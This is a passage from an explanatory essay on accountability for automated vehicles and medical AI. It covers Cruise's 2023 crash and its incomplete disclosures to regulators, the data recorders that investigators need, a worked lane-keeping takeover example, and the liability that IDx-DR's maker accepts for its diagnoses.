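### How Cruise lost its licence

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost its permits because of what its car did and what the company told regulators. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

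The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and tried to play a video of the whole event. Connection problems interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA.

The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Financial penalties followed much later:

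| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Misleading the commission about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution if Cruise met certain conditions. Cruise also settled privately with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million, according to news reports.

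The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a tiny sum beside the billions General Motors had invested. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. High costs and growing competition also contributed to that decision.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement more than a plan to deceive. Whatever the reason, the company had a complete video but failed to give a full account. Regulators need the power to obtain the original data themselves, as well as staff who can interpret it.

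### What records an inquiry needs

An ordinary event data recorder stores measurements such as speed, braking and steering for a few seconds around a crash. That may be enough to reconstruct how a human driver crashed, but investigating a harmful takeover also requires a record of what the machine detected and why it acted.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry a fuller recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why the machine caused an accident. The word "ethical" refers to the recorder's role in establishing responsibility, so a machine does not need moral rules to carry one.

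The recorder in an ethics-aware controller should also store the moral considerations that affected the decision, the values assigned to them, the rules that applied and the options the controller rejected. A final score alone is not enough, because Narayanan's controller produces one even when no rule applies.

Existing legal requirements are narrower. California's permit rules require a recorder that covers the 30 seconds before a collision. A recorder that met only this minimum would have missed the most important part of the Cruise crash, because the dragging came after the first impact. It would also have stored nothing from the Waymo taxis on Route 101, because they hit nobody. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers a type of Level 3 lane-keeping system, requires a different kind of log, which includes when the system switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and which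 software it was running.

Fuller records reduce privacy, because they could reveal where a driver goes and include footage of the people she passes. A car could limit this problem by overwriting most data after a short time unless there is a collision, a takeover or a resisted correction.

### Tracing a harmful takeover

The driver who leaves her lane to avoid debris shows why each record matters. Suppose a ladder lies on the road ahead. She steers round it, her car steers her back, and it hits a motorcyclist who has drawn level with her:

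| Time | What happens | Record needed | Possible mistake without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds before impact | She steers round the ladder | Video of the road ahead | She was drifting out of her lane |
| 2.5 seconds before | The software classes her steering as unintentional | The reason for the takeover and the readings behind it | The car corrected a real error |
| 2 seconds before | She resists the correction with a force of 40 newtons | Her force on the wheel, separate from the motor's | She turned into the motorcyclist herself |
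| 9 days after | The company updates the software | The version running at the time | The new version passes a test, so the old one was safe |

After a crash, the police investigate first. If the car's recorder stores only the angle of the steering wheel, they cannot tell whether the driver or the steering motor turned it. They may well doubt a driver who says her car steered itself, and charge her with careless driving.

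A separate record of the force she applied would support her account, but it would not prove that the car broke the rules. The EU limit on the force needed to override a correction is 50 newtons, so a car that resisted her 40 newtons could still be legal. The inquiry would have to ask whether the limit is too high or whether the software should have treated her resistance as evidence that she was acting intentionally. Only a regulator could change the limit for every car.

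In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the regulator, NHTSA, if an automated driving system or a Level 2 driver assistance system was in use. Emergency lane-keeping on its own is Level 0, so NHTSA may never hear about a crash in which only that feature was in use. If ten police forces each investigated one such crash, all ten might blame the driver, and nobody would notice that the same software was involved every time.

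A lawsuit could still uncover the cause, but the motorcyclist's lawyer would need to know that the car had intervened and obtain the records before they were overwritten. ArentFox Schiff reports that campaigners want crash data tools like those in aviation, which would give victims as well as investigators access to the data. If the case settled privately, other owners of the same model might not learn what caused the crash.

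The records might show that the software gave her steering no weight because she had not used her indicator. To find out why engineers chose that rule and who approved it, an inquiry would also need design documents, test results and the names of the people who made the decision. Without them, the inquiry could establish what the car did but would have nobody to question.

### A medical system whose maker accepts liability

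In medicine, at least one company has agreed in advance to answer for its machine's decisions. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A trained operator photographs the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it correctly, and it carries malpractice insurance.

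In the trial that supported its authorisation, the system detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 others needlessly. The maker therefore accepted liability knowing that the system would make some errors.

Liability for diagnostic software is easier to accept than liability for a takeover. The photographs survive, so a specialist can later examine exactly what the software examined, whereas a road scene is gone in seconds unless the car records it. A needless referral usually means an extra appointment for the patient, but a needless steering correction can kill someone who never agreed to use the product. Digital Diagnostics can also specify the camera, the operator's training and which patients are suitable,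 while a carmaker cannot control what falls onto a motorway.

A carmaker could still make a similar promise for takeovers within stated conditions, such as dry motorways with clear lane markings. It would have to define those conditions precisely, because otherwise it could refuse a claim by arguing that the road was slightly wet. The medical promise is also limited, since it covers the diagnosis but not the patient's later care. If the software correctly refers a patient and the clinic forgets to tell her, the clinic is responsible for the delay.
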